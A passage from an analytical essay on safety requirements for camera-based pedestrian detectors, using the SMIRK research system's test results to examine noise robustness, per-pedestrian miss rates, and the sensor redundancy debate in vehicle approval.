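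The group also set measurable limits, and engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 new simulated images.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
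| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but it fails the last one as they worded it. That requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, which leaves a limit of 1% for sequences with more misses. In the results, they compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3% and count it as a pass. This is the only requirement about consecutive misses, which matter most to a car that tracks objects from frame to frame.

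The anomaly detector caused the failure, and its effect was very uneven. The test images show three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The group's results for men, women and children let readers work out whom the anomaly detector rejected after YOLOv5 had found them.

| Figure | Missed by YOLOv5 alone | Missed with anomaly detector | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
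| Woman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. His miss rate rose about fiftyfold, from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the average precision over all images fell only from 0.994 to 0.988, and the overall scores passed. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which may be why the anomaly detector flagged him as unusual. Most of the child's misses occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the operating conditions.

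Faint noise could make the anomaly detector reject more pedestrians that YOLOv5 has correctly found. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs part of the image and rejects it if the mean squared difference from the original exceeds 0.004. An autoencoder can hardly reproduce random noise, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ should add roughly σ² to the difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 8 grey levels adds about 0.001, a quarter of the limit. A pedestrian with a difference of 0.0032 in the clean image would then be rejected, even if YOLOv5 still detected him with a high score. Resizing would average out some of the noise, so the true effect is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

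Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly in every later frame, because its operating conditions never include more than one object. One bad frame can therefore affect the whole encounter, rather than a fraction of a second as in most systems.

None of this happened in the simulated drives. SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed another 25 runs with small random changes to scenario parameters such as speeds and distances. None of these changes were made to pixel values, so the runs did not test the effect of noise. If the 50 runs were a random sample, they would rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence.

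Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, and contain nothing that the group did not put there. They used only tests because they consider testing more mature than formal proof for networks of this kind. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its value lies in the published detail, which lets outsiders find problems such as the one with the road worker.

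### Writing a requirement for camera noise

SMIRK's safety case lacks a requirement for noise, but its format can accommodate one. Three parts of such a requirement come from Hu and colleagues: the transformation of the image, its range, and the outputs that must stay the same. An approval also needs a tolerated failure rate, a confidence level and the operating conditions. A complete requirement for an emergency brake might read:

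*In dry daylight, for at least 99% of pedestrians between 3 and 50 metres away who are at most half hidden, the noise of this camera makes the detector miss the pedestrian in at most 2% of frames, with 95% confidence.*

The distances and the limit on hidden pedestrians in the operating conditions come from Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, which proposes restrictions like these so that tests can cover the remaining situations. Evidence for this part has to come from scenes drawn at random from the stated conditions, which rules out COCO photographs and simulated roads where nothing unexpected ever appears.

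**Transformation.** "The noise of this camera" means measured noise. An engineer can point the camera at a fixed scene, take a thousand images and record how much each pixel varies at each brightness. The engineer then has to add the simulated noise before the camera's filtering, compression and resizing, because these steps spread the errors between pixels.

Test software can do part of this work. Kitware's NRTK package can simulate sensor noise with a model of the sensor, as well as vibration, poor focus and haze, according to its guide *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*. It has no function for video compression errors, unstable frame rates or a camera's night mode. According to the guide, performance should also fall in proportion to the noise. That is doubtful for a single object, because the threshold either keeps a detection or discards it.

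The range runs from the weakest to the strongest noise the camera produces in these conditions. Studies of human vision have a smaller role here than Hu and colleagues gave them. These studies show that people cope with much stronger noise, so the requirement is reasonable, but they cannot show how much noise this camera produces.

After the confidence threshold and NMS, the output must still contain a box labeled "person" that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the pedestrian. The score may change, and the box may move slightly. A separate requirement should cover new boxes in the car's path, because unnecessary braking can also cause deaths.

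**Failure rate.** The 2% has to follow from what the vehicle can survive. Suppose an encounter lasts four seconds, or 60 frames at 15 images a second, and the tracker drops a pedestrian after five misses in a row. Suppose also that noise may cause such a drop in at most one encounter in a million. If misses are independent, the probability of a drop is about 60 times p⁵, where p is the miss rate per frame:

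60 · p⁵ ≤ 0.000001, which gives p ≤ 2.8%

A limit of 2% leaves some margin. But if 80% of misses follow another miss, the formula for persistent misses gives

60 · p · 0.2 · 0.8⁴ ≤ 0.000001, which gives p ≤ 0.00002%

The tolerable miss rate is then one in five million instead of one in 36. The requirement is therefore incomplete without video evidence that misses caused by noise are independent. Photon noise makes independence plausible, but YOLOv3's misses persisted strongly in Jha and colleagues' simulator.

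An engineer could take 300 pedestrians at random from suitable recordings and run the detector on 150 noisy copies of each pedestrian's image. That makes 45,000 runs, which take two and a half minutes at 300 images a second. If the detector never misses anyone, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such pedestrians have a miss rate above 2% under that noise.

Some of the 300 would probably fail because the detector misses them even in the original image. These belong under a requirement for ordinary accuracy, but the report should include their number. Otherwise, a detector could pass the noise test by finding only the easy pedestrians.

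### Where the argument breaks

The test satisfies the requirement as written, but it does not show that the detector meets the goal of one lost pedestrian in a million encounters. The remaining 1% of pedestrians could have any miss rate. Showing that fewer than one pedestrian in a million is at risk would require testing about three million different pedestrians without a failure. The obstacle is finding that many real people in real scenes. An engineer can make more noisy copies of the same 300 with little computing time, but these copies cannot replace new pedestrians.

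| Part of the requirement | Evidence that can support it | Common substitute that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Scenes sampled at random from them | A public photo collection |
| Transformation | Measurements of the actual camera | Gaussian noise added after resizing |
| Range | The camera's weakest and strongest noise | A PSNR limit |
| Outputs | Boxes matched to each pedestrian | mAP or mean confidence |
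| Failure rate | Misses per pedestrian, and their streaks in video | An average over all pedestrians |
| Confidence | Trials fixed in advance, on new scenes | A certificate for one image |

Replacing each pedestrian's miss rate with an average causes the largest error. If 1,000 pedestrians each have a miss rate of 1% and the misses are independent, the tracker will practically never drop anyone. But the average is also 1% if the detector never misses 980 of them and misses the other 20 in half of all frames. In a 60-frame encounter, each of those 20 then has a 62% chance of being missed five frames in a row, so the tracker drops about 12 people.

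mAP does not even give that average at the working threshold. Fraunhofer makes the general point that one averaged metric reveals little about a model's weak points, and the road worker in SMIRK is a good example.

A guarantee that assumes a certain noise level can fail just as badly on a real camera. In the simple model used earlier, the detector misses a pedestrian with a score of 0.31 in 2.3% of frames. If the real camera's noise is 1.5 times as strong as the laboratory noise and shifts the score in proportion, the miss rate rises to 9.1%, and five misses in a row become about a thousand times as likely. An engineer who cites Liu and colleagues' certificates for an ordinary camera runs this risk.

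Formal proofs do not yet cover full-size YOLO models or ordinary camera noise, so they cannot replace these tests. A safety case can use such proofs for a small component, such as a network that locates a runway in an otherwise controlled image.

Attack results cannot be used to fill in the failure-rate row either. They belong in the security part of the case, as paragraph 5 of Article 15 indicates.

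This evidence also applies only to the software version tested. New weights, a different image decoder or a lower-precision chip can move scores across the detection threshold, so a developer who updates the detector has to repeat the tests.

### Whether one failure should disqualify a detector

Hu and colleagues called YOLOv4 unsafe after one noisy photograph. The case for that verdict is stronger than a single test suggests. If ordinary safety software gives a wrong output for a valid input, engineers treat it as a defect and have to find the cause before the product ships. Nobody can do that for a neural network with millions of weights. A failure without a visible cause also suggests that the detector relies on something other than what makes a pedestrian recognisable. Its successes on other images are then weaker evidence that it is reliable, because nobody knows which new images resemble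 the tested ones in the features the network uses.

This rule would reject every detector. All eight YOLO models in Liu and colleagues' tests stopped detecting some objects when faint noise was added, and Ford and colleagues' theory implies that even a very reliable detector probably fails on some image close to the original. A test that every detector fails cannot help a regulator choose the safer one, and Hu and colleagues themselves dropped the demand for identical outputs in 2022.

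Someone who holds the strict view can accept that consequence. Perhaps no current detector should be used where it is the only thing that prevents a collision.

Supporters of system-level approval point out that engineers have long built safe machines from parts that sometimes fail. Under both ISO 21448 and UL 4600, risk is judged for the whole product, and Article 15 explicitly allows robustness to be achieved through backup systems. SMIRK's tests also show that a flawless component does not guarantee a safe system. In the two scenarios that ended in a collision, it recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame and braked at once, but the pedestrian was already too close.

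If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, and either one can trigger the brakes, the car misses only one pedestrian in 10,000.

SMIRK, however, brakes only if its radar and camera both detect the pedestrian. With the same miss rates, it would miss 1.99% of pedestrians, almost twice as many as either sensor alone. The anomaly detector adds another step that can reject a real person. Borg and colleagues chose this design because a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do little about a car that brakes hard for no reason. The extra checks therefore protect against false alarms, and the driver is the only backup for a missed pedestrian.

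A driverless car does not have that backup. Even where there is a driver, EASA cautions that merely putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes would restore the protection, but the car would then also brake for false alarms from either one.

The 1 in 10,000 figure also assumes that the camera and radar miss pedestrians independently. If the radar also misses one tenth of the pedestrians the camera misses, perhaps because they are small, far away or partly hidden, the car misses one in 1,000, ten times as many. Camera noise doesn't affect radar, which favours the system view, but it mostly hides pedestrians who were already hard to detect, and some of them will be hard for the radar to detect too.

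Supporters of the system view are right about what should decide an approval, but so far they can rarely carry out the calculation. Redundancy can compensate for a known miss rate, but the published studies of noise do not report how often a detector misses individual objects under a real camera's noise, how long the misses last, or how often a second sensor fails on the same people. Until a manufacturer has measured these, a regulator cannot calculate whether the backup is adequate. A failure caused by imperceptible noise in a single photograph is therefore a good reason to demand these measurements before deciding whether to reject the detector.
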